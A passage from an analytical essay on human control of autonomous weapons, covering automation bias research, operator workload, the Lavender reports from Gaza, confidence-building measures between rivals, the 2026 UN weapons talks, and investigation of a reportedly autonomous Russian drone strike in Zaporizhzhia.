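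Afterwards, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, which meant changing the software, displays and training. Britain decided to check each aircraft's IFF after take-off and to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. The US Army rewrote some of Patriot's software and tried out a larger command post with a fuller picture of the airspace. Early results were disappointing. In a 2006 test of the new version, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley, whose team had warned that the crews' training was inadequate.

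Telling crews to trust their machines less might have stopped the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but it would not have helped on the Vincennes, where the machine's data were right. In both cases, checking a second source would have given the crew a reason to hold fire. The Vincennes crew only had to look at the altitude display, while the Patriot crew needed the unencrypted codes or a working link to headquarters.

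### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they had ten more, with ten or seven seconds for each and part of the aircraft often hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it was fully tested or still in training, and whether it was right.

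In one study, people with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that a short introductory course could lead some operators to rely on AI too much, though the study measured what people already knew and didn't train anyone.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. But these percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent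 for the public, according to a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and treats this as algorithm aversion. These figures are probably far too high. The study counts anyone who didn't switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the number of rounds analysed is about what we would expect if all the easier rounds with AI advice were included. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had therefore probably already answered correctly.

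The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but it may not be due to their training. West Point selects its students, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. The cadets also got 77 percent correct in practice, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but can't remove every such difference. Every participant also gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a real operator often sees the machine's answer first.

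None of these people operated weapons for a living. Kahn and colleagues call the behavioural research on automation bias in the military limited, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested serving operators on their own targeting system. Findings from other fields are mixed. In the *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because they cared about the result.

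However, an earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more such errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a system get 500 targets right has little reason to look hard at the next one, so a better system's remaining mistakes can be harder to catch. Doing one's own job doesn't guarantee careful checking either. The Patriot crews were doing theirs, but according to Hawley, the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and had trained them to trust the machine. A laboratory experiment on individuals would not reveal that kind of organisational influence.

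### How many machines one person can supervise

Operators may have less time than planned because they are watching several machines. Robotics researchers estimate the number that one person can handle from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine can safely work alone, and interaction time is how long the person must spend on it before it can do so again:

number of machines = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

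If a drone can safely fly alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can manage 120 ÷ 20 + 1, or 7 drones. While one drone flies alone, the operator has time to attend to six others. If each drone instead needs a 60-second review of a proposed strike, the operator can manage only 3.

Even these figures are too high, because they assume that the drones need attention in perfect rotation and that the operator never pauses. In practice, two drones will often need attention at once, and one must wait. If these needs arise at random and the time each takes varies around an average of 20 seconds, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 32 seconds with seven drones and about 11 seconds with four. With three drones that each need an average of 60 seconds, the average wait is about 48 seconds.

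Simultaneous alarms are worse. If jamming causes all seven drones to need help at once, the last one waits two minutes. A loitering weapon can cover 6 km in that time, so a recall could easily come too late. With 60-second reviews, the last of three drones would wait just as long. An operator who sees a queue will also be tempted to shorten every review, which improves the measured interaction time but leads to worse decisions.

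Switching between machines takes time too. If an operator needs 10 seconds to remember what a drone was doing and what is around it, each drone takes 30 seconds of attention instead of 20, and the limit falls from seven drones to five. On the Vincennes, Rogers had only one aircraft to judge, but he was also fighting gunboats and commanding two other warships.

A commander should therefore treat the formula as an upper limit and test crews on their worst few minutes. What a drone does while it waits for an operator's answer also matters. If it holds fire, the mission loses some targets when the queue is long, but if it attacks when nobody answers, the operator can lose control just by being busy.

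### Review times in Gaza

The best-known claim about hurried reviews comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Their sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, and had added nothing except a stamp of approval. The reporters also wrote that the military knew the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

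The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Kahn and colleagues also consider the reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a Washington Post investigation, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

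These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A directive can require an independent examination while some officers, with dozens of names to review in a day, spend 20 seconds on each. Accounts from a handful of officers don't establish how long a typical review took, and the directive isn't evidence that anyone followed it. The military could settle much of this by releasing the times at which reviewers opened and approved each target, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

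If the 20-second account is right, the check could have caught very few mistakes. Confirming that a target is male would reveal an error only when the program had marked a woman, so a civilian man who shared a militant's name would pass. If 10 percent of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were listed by mistake, though the military did not attack everyone on the list. If commanders instead chose to accept a low level of confidence, even careful reviewers would have approved many of the same targets under the rules they had. Responsibility would then lie mainly with the commanders who set the threshold.

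### Which remedies work

More training is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit but don't prove one, and the Patriot crews of 2003 were fully trained by the standards of the time. The content of training seems to matter more than the hours, since a crew that has never seen the system fail in training will probably not expect failures in combat. Hawley criticises rote drills and wants crews to practise active thinking, and the Defense Science Board's full study recommended confusing scenarios that include surprises.

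A forced delay helps only if useful new information can arrive while people wait. The Tornado would probably have survived a short delay, because its changing path would have corrected the classification. On the Vincennes, Rogers declined advice to fire at 20 miles and waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away, but in the extra time he received only false reports that it was descending. Delay is also dangerous if the threat is a real missile. There is much less excuse for skipping the delay before a planned strike on a building.

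Operators may judge better if they have to think before they see the software's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and two colleagues at Harvard tested 199 people on a nutrition task with an AI adviser. Some had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who received it immediately with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, so a military that chooses its software by asking operators what they prefer might reject such designs. An operator reviewing a strike could likewise record what the object seems to be before the software shows its classification.

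A second reviewer can, in theory, sharply reduce errors. If two people each let through 20 percent of wrong targets and judge independently, only 4 percent get past both. But if the second follows the first, the figure stays at 20 percent. Rogers got the task force commander's agreement before firing, but the commander was on another ship with no usable live data link and could judge only what the Vincennes crew told him. On the Vincennes itself, three other crew members supported the false report of a descent, and the investigators weren't sure they had reached that view independently. A second reviewer therefore needs separate information and shouldn't see the first one's decision.

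Some experimental evidence supports telling operators how uncertain the system is. The cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was fully tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. A percentage beside each target might not work as well as the plain description of testing the cadets were given, because an accuracy figure from testing can mislead where real targets are rare, as in the valley. A display reading "no IFF reply, unencrypted codes not loaded" would have been more useful to the Patriot crew than a confidence score.

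Commanders can also measure whether reviewers are exercising judgement. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into real X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. A military could similarly plant wrong targets among the proposals, provided that the software makes it impossible to send a weapon to them. Commanders can also learn from the refusal rate on real proposals. If 10 percent of proposals are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those, the chance of getting through 100 proposals without a refusal is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A reviewer who has approved all 100 is either working with an unusually good system or hardly checking, and commanders could use planted targets to find out which.

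## Talking with adversaries about autonomous weapons

A rival government can see a country's drones, but it can't see whether an operator studied a target for ten minutes or approved it in one second, so it has to guess how the country will use them. If it guesses that the drones will attack without waiting for a person, it may let its own weapons do the same or order its crews to shoot sooner. Confidence-building measures are steps short of a treaty that rivals take to reduce the chance of misreading each other. Nuclear powers have used them since the 1960s.

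A negotiator who wants such a measure has to decide what to ask for, what to reveal, which channel to use and how either side could check the other's word.

### What to seek

The more a negotiator asks for, the more the other side has to be able to check.

| Aim | Example | What a rival would have to check | Older agreement with a similar aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | Uncrewed boats keep 500 metres from the other navy's ships | Conduct that its own crews can watch | US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 |
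| Limits on use | No autonomous attacks on people | Whether a person chose each target | Protocol on blinding laser weapons, 1995 |
| Limits on possession | No weapons able to select their own targets | What the software in every depot can do | US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 |

The Incidents at Sea agreement is the usual model for the first aim. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, cut each other off and aimed their guns at each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships two days in a row in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea just after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

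The agreement required ships shadowing the other side to keep a safe distance, and captains to announce their manoeuvres with agreed signals. It forbade simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. It did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail.

The US and Soviet navies both had a selfish reason to comply with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, since a collision could sink either side's ship. Captains could see violations, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Naval officers handled complaints through their attachés and at a yearly meeting, mostly out of public view. John Lehman, President Reagan's Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents had become far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Relations had also improved for part of that time, so the decline can't all be credited to the agreement, but the navies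 kept meeting after relations worsened again. The agreement didn't prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ones off Crimea, in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Scharre had worked on the first version of the Pentagon's directive, and Horowitz worked on the 2023 revision. They were thinking mainly of the air and the sea, where rival forces meet in peacetime. If a crewed ship suddenly turns towards another, someone can radio its captain to ask why. An uncrewed ship that turns may be following an order, malfunctioning or reacting to something its designers never considered, and its own government may not know which.

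The 1972 text relied on people's judgement, for instance by asking pilots to use great caution and prudence near the other side's ships. Engineers can't program prudence, so a new agreement would need to specify distances, speeds and signals. Suppose one navy's patrol boat follows anything that comes within 500 metres, and the other navy's boat turns towards anything that follows it. When the two boats meet, they will close on each other even though neither government ordered it. If the navies shared those two rules, their engineers could find the problem in an afternoon.

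Small reductions in risk matter when encounters are frequent. If uncrewed vessels from two navies meet 200 times a year, and each meeting has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in gunfire, the chance of gunfire at least once in a year is about 63 percent. If agreed distances cut the risk per meeting to 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance falls to about 18 percent. These numbers are invented, and no one has published real ones.

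Rivals would also have to agree how seriously to take an attack on a machine. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people would be disproportionate. Both incidents were probably easier to settle because the drones had no crew. The lack of a crew may also have made the incidents more likely, since the attackers could expect a mild response.

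An incidents agreement would do little for people in a war that has already started. It would not protect a soldier in Ukraine trying to surrender to a drone. To protect that soldier, a negotiator has to seek limits on use or possession, which makes the other two questions, what to reveal and how to check, much harder.

### What to reveal

Suppose a navy tells its rival that its armed patrol boats fire only at vessels that approach within 500 metres at more than 30 knots. The rival's captains now know how to avoid being fired on, and a fishing boat that drifts too close at 5 knots won't be fired on either. But the rival also knows that a boarding party can approach safely at 29 knots.

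Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a trade-off between openness and security prevents most agreements. A state has to reveal enough for its rival to see that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it. If no level of openness both shows compliance and keeps the state secure, the two states may keep arming even though both would prefer a deal.

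A commander can still safely disclose a limit if the rival's best response to it is something the commander wants anyway. For example, a rival that learns a keep-out distance does best in peacetime to stay outside it. Disclosing the half-hour search limit in the valley would be unsafe, because radar crews who knew it would switch off their radars and wait for the search to end.

| Fact | How it reassures a rival | How a rival could exploit it |
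|---|---|---|
| Where autonomous weapons will never operate | His forces there needn't fear a machine's mistake | He can move valuable targets there |
| How close a vessel may come | His captains can stay clear | He can probe just outside the line |
| Who can recall a weapon, and through which office | He knows whom to call | He may try to disrupt that office |
| What a weapon does when its link fails | He knows whether jamming could set off an attack | He learns whether jamming would stop one |
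| Exact target profile and search time | He can see that ambulances don't match | He can build decoys and wait |

The row about lost links is the most awkward. If the weapons end their mission when jammed, telling a rival so reassures him that his jammers won't start a fight, but it also tells him that jamming will defeat the whole attack. Some commanders might prefer him to believe that the drones become more dangerous when jammed. That belief could deter jamming, but in a crisis it might also persuade him to destroy the drones on the ground.

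A state can sometimes get most of the benefit of disclosure by revealing an outer limit instead of the actual setting. A navy could promise that its boats will never fire on a vessel more than 2 km away and keep the real threshold secret. It could also disclose more about peacetime patrols than about wartime missions. But these statements help only if the rival believes them, and a government planning a surprise attack would make the same ones.

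### Which channel to use

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's long messages. The two governments set up a direct line the following June. They used a teleprinter because officials thought written messages were less open to misunderstanding than speech. They first made serious use of the line during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate.

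A government whose drones had strayed would need to send much the same message. But a drone attack may be over before officials can use a hotline, so the hotline is more useful for preventing a second attack than the first. The government can also make its claim of a malfunction more convincing by visibly grounding its other drones of that type.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. American officials tend to see such calls as a way to manage a crisis, while Chinese officials often seem to see them as something the other side earns by behaving well. An agreement on a hotline should therefore name the people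 who will answer, and the two sides should test the line when there is no crisis.

*The Age of AI* (2021), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, argues that rivals should start discussing AI-enabled weapons before a crisis. It argues that these weapons will be harder to count and understand than nuclear ones and may act faster than leaders can confer. Leaders who first discuss them in a crisis will have almost no time to interpret unfamiliar behaviour. The book recommends that rivals talk regularly about the wars they don't want to fight, compare their doctrines and limits even if parts stay secret, and agree on ways to give leaders more time to decide.

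Rivals may use such talks to gather intelligence, or to appear reasonable while they build what they like. The book acknowledges that Kissinger's experience of arms control was with missiles that satellites could count. Schmidt also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he has since founded companies that make military drones. The argument for talking early still seems right, if only because two governments couldn't agree on definitions in the hours after an attack. The UN's expert group needed about a decade to agree on what it was discussing.

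When officials won't meet, former officials and academics sometimes can, in what diplomats call Track II talks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run talks on AI and security since 2019, and participants produced a shared glossary. Such groups can test ideas that no government wants to propose first, but they can't commit governments to those ideas.

### Why checking is hard

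Under the 1987 missile treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors watched. The missiles were large, factories could not replace them quickly, and a destroyed missile could not be restored.

Two drones from the same production line may differ only in a setting that makes one wait for an operator's approval. Photographs won't show the setting. An inspector who reads the software would have to understand it, know that the drone runs that version, and trust the owner not to change it after the visit. The owner would be unlikely to allow the inspection, since the code also contains the target profiles.

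Watching a battle doesn't show whether a weapon chose its own target either. If a drone hits a lorry while jammers are blocking every radio link, the drone may have found the lorry itself, or an operator may have locked it onto the lorry a few seconds earlier, and the lorry's driver would see the same attack in both cases.

A ban based on a weapon's capability, the test that the UN expert group's chair applies, would be somewhat easier to check than one based on its use, because inspectors could look for the capability instead of asking about each attack. But it would also ban many weapons whose crews now approve every shot, and the states that own them would be unlikely to accept it.

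### Partial answers

Adversaries could let each other's observers into the control rooms of drone units to watch operators approve or refuse targets. There is a precedent in the Stockholm Document of 1986, in which members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, along with neutral European states, agreed to announce large exercises in advance and accept inspections on their territory. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise the following year. The host of a control room visit could bring in extra operators, but would have more trouble faking the rest of the system. If a unit can launch 500 attack drones at once and has 20 operators and few radio channels, visitors can infer that people are unlikely to approve each attack.

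In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed a way to check individual attacks. For each attack, a sealed recorder would store what the operator saw, who authorised the strike and when. The state would keep this record secret but deposit a short code computed from it, called a cryptographic hash, with an international body. Changing a single letter in the record would change the code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the record from the code. If another state later complained about an attack, the body could ask for the record, recompute the code and check whether it matched the deposited one.

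A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the deposit, but the record could have been false from the start, so the recorder itself has to resist tampering. The owner might also leave out an attack. Complaints help with that, because the people under attack know when and where the drone struck, and the owner would have to produce a record of the strike whose code was deposited before anyone asked for it.

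Inspectors could also choose records at random. If 5 percent of a state's attacks had no human authorisation, inspectors who checked 60 records would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one violation. If the share were 1 percent, the chance would fall to about 45 percent. These figures hold only if every attack has a record and the records are genuine.

This scheme is probably the most promising of the technical ideas because it reveals nothing about attacks that nobody questions. But states at war would have to hand secret records to outsiders, and even a genuine record might show only that an operator had clicked. No state is publicly known to have adopted the scheme.

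**Visible limits.** A rival can often see where weapons are, how many there are and how far they can fly, but can't see their software. Two states could therefore agree to keep armed drones 100 km from a shared border, or to store the warheads separately. If a drone has a range of 30 km, satellite images can show that it is no immediate threat to an airfield 300 km away. Such limits work less well for small drones, which are easy to hide. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine brought drones close to Russian airfields inside ordinary-looking lorries.

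**Signals that are costly to fake.** The political scientist James Fearon distinguished in 1997 between signals that cost money when a government sends them and signals that cost it later if it breaks its word. In either case, a signal separates honest governments from dishonest ones only if:

cost to an honest government < value of being believed < cost to a dishonest one

Suppose a government fits its drones with a hardware lock that stops them from firing without a fresh code from an operator, and that convincing rivals that people approve its attacks is worth $50 million to it. If it always meant to have people approve attacks, the lock might cost it $10 million. A government that secretly planned autonomous attacks would also lose the ability to make them, worth perhaps $200 million, so it wouldn't fit the lock. But if technicians can remove the lock in an hour, the dishonest government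 loses little by fitting it, and rivals can't infer anything from the lock. Jamming raises the honest government's cost, because its drones can't fire when the code doesn't get through. The lock is therefore most expensive in wars with heavy jamming, which is also where rivals most want the reassurance.

Spending on people is harder to reverse. A military that trains thousands of operators and buys the radio capacity to connect them has paid for something it would hardly need if its drones chose their own targets. This spending would not prove that the operators decide anything in practice, but a rival who also had observers' reports and a few verified records would have good reason to be less afraid.

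### The United States, China and the declarations

The most specific commitment between the two leading military AI powers is about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. Their statement didn't define human control, offer a way to check it or cover conventional weapons, and it didn't rule out AI in the warning systems that would inform such a decision. Both governments probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that choice. But each can now quote the public statement if the other's plans seem to change.

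In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither name mentions weapons, and it isn't clear that a stray military drone would count as an AI incident. The next exchange was due by November, but whether it took place is unclear. If the channel covers military accidents, it would be the closest measure yet to what Horowitz and Scharre proposed, though it would set no rules for the weapons themselves.

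Larger groups of states have made voluntary declarations. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states endorsed it, but Russia and China did not. The separate REAIM conferences began in The Hague the same year with a call to action that both the United States and China supported. China did not endorse the document from the second conference, in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, signed its document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

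These texts can still help allies agree on training, testing and legal reviews. They are a weak way to reassure rivals, because the rivals who most need reassurance have mostly not signed the same text.

### How the UN talks ended

The United States, Russia and China all belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, they agreed to work for two more years but did not commit to binding rules, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

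On 29 October, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. China abstained. The American vote was a change from 2023, when the United States supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

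Governments came to Geneva with different plans. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, had reported in October that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish drafting a protocol (a binding addition to the convention) within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed taking two years. The table compares these plans with the American one and the outcome, using figures from *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final document by 日本時事新聞.

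| Plan | Product | Deadline | Days of meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The adopted plan therefore combines Schialer's deadline with the number of days per year that the United States wanted. It provides 20 days in all, and the seven countries wanted more than that for 2027 alone.

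The United States argued in its working paper that states could carry out a non-binding text without waiting for ratification, and revise it as technology and military practice changed. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians. In September, Russia's delegate had similarly told a preparatory meeting that the expert group "should remain a forum for discussions" and that taking the subject to another forum would be counterproductive, according to the United Nations transcript. Austria replied that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve anything. China supported developing rules within the convention but didn't ask for a binding treaty.

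Procedure took up much of the week. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. It had used a similar tactic in 2024, when it would confirm the rules only if the meeting restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). In 2026 the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they couldn't carry out the planned review of the convention.

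*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account is partly second-hand because the talks were closed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of Schialer's text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposed protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. Over the following hours it became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that members would presume to be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.

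At about 2 a.m., the text on the screen was a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

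The final document doesn't name the states that objected or give their reasons. According to a Reuters report in Business Standard, about 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said only that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. It seems safe to conclude that Russia blocked the stronger wording at the end and that the United States also opposed a commitment to binding rules. It is less certain how hard the United States pressed on the last night.

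The expert group's mandate is to draft an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it will be. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will then recommend a legal form, including whether members should adopt the text as a binding protocol.

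This goes a little further than the previous mandate. In 2023, members asked the group only to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The group agreed on those elements in September, the conference endorsed them, and the group must now turn them into the instrument itself. But the group also adopts its report by consensus, so the United States or Russia could block a recommendation for a protocol there, or later block the protocol itself at the members' meeting in 2028.

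A protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, and 17 of the convention's members had stayed out. Russia and the United States could likewise stay out of a protocol on autonomous weapons. They may be blocking one because they fear it would still shape their allies' policies, other countries' purchases and what courts regard as lawful. If so, they agree with the campaigners that a protocol would matter.

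Thöni called the result a significant achievement and said that states would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's Turkish-language report *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. He also said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can regulate, although delegates had just deleted both ideas from the mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed", according to Anews. She acknowledged that the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

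The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity but thought the large majority for negotiations had sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster and that "diplomats are very slow". The fairest summary is probably that of an unnamed diplomat from a country that wants new law, who told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

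Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. Governments that gave up on consensus did this to negotiate the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. States could negotiate a new treaty faster this way and include firm prohibitions, but Russia, the United States and Israel would almost certainly stay out.

日本時事新聞 argues against that route because a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would bind Japan without limiting its neighbours' weapons. The mine ban gives this objection some support. Russia never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because of the threat from Russia. But most members have kept to the ban, and a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people might protect civilians in many wars that don't involve a great power.

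Neither route offers much soon to two rivals who fear each other's drones. The convention has no inspectors, so even under a binding protocol they would still need a way to check each other's software. They could agree on safe distances between uncrewed vessels, or on whom to call after an accident, without waiting for the expert group's next meeting on 1 March 2027.

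## Finding out afterwards whether people were in control

After an attack, an investigator has more evidence than a rival watching from outside. It may include wreckage, witness accounts and, if the attacker cooperates, the attacker's records. To judge whether people were in control, the investigator has to reconstruct the task assignment and everything that happened to it before the strike.

| What to establish | Records needed | Who usually holds them |
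|---|---|---|
| The assignment people gave | Written order, legal advice, settings loaded before launch | The attacker's command; the weapon's memory |
| The limits that applied | Conditions from the weapon's review, rules of engagement, maximum settings | The attacker's defence ministry; the manufacturer |
| What the system sensed | Camera and sensor recordings, the labels it gave to objects, the exact software version | The weapon's memory; the control station, if the link worked |
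| Every change, and who ordered it | Orders, acknowledgements and logins, with times | The control station; the communications provider |
| Whether anyone could have stopped the attack | Link logs, staff rosters, recordings of operators' screens | The attacker; the other side's radio monitors |

The attacker holds most of these records. It may investigate itself and keep the result private, as the Pentagon has so far done with Minab. The side under attack usually has only wreckage, its own radio monitoring and survivors' accounts. This evidence can show what a weapon was able to do, but seldom what its users knew.

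The sensor record is often the hardest to get, because a loitering weapon destroys its memory when it attacks. If jamming has cut the link, nobody else has a copy. Designers could add a crash-proof memory like an airliner's flight recorder, but it would add weight and the enemy might recover it first. The weapon could also send its record in short bursts while the link works, which would cover the flight but perhaps not the final choice of target.

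A stored label such as "radar, 93 percent" gives the software's conclusion without the reason for it. If a recording survives, engineers can replay it to see whether the software picks the same object again, but they need the exact version of the software used on that flight. They can then alter the picture, for instance by removing a shadow, to find out what led to the choice.

Suppose one of the weapons in the valley kills a family on the road below the ridge. Whether anyone could have stopped the attack may depend on a few seconds. According to the records, a surveillance drone first filmed the family at 21:14:00, the operator noticed them at 21:15:30, and the weapon flew out of radio contact at 21:15:50. The operator needed 15 seconds to decide and 10 to send a recall, so he or she would have finished sending the order at 21:15:55, five seconds too late.

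The operator doesn't seem to be at fault. But someone watching the video from the start could have recalled the weapon with about a minute to spare, so the investigator should ask why nobody was watching. Whether the operator was at fault also depends on the accuracy of the clock at the operator's desk. If it was ten seconds fast, the operator actually saw the family at 21:15:20 and had time to act.

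### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 km from the front. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The first reports were of two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India.

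In a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic specialists concluded that software had picked the final target of a Russian drone that killed three people. Ruberry (2026), summarising the findings in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

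*NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news site Meduza, sets out the evidence. The drones, a type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars.

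One module was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain, which a drone can compare with its camera's view to stay on course. It also held code that, according to the Ukrainian experts, showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. These included propane tanks, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita.

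The missing antennas and the radio silence make a remote pilot unlikely. A drone steered through a fibre-optic cable needs no antenna either, but it would leave behind a spool and a long cable. As Rzeczpospolita notes, the drone could still have followed a programmed route to a fixed point. It could have used the terrain images to navigate there. Only the code indicates that software chose the target instead, so that conclusion rests mainly on how Ukrainian specialists read the code. No outside laboratory is publicly known to have checked their reading.

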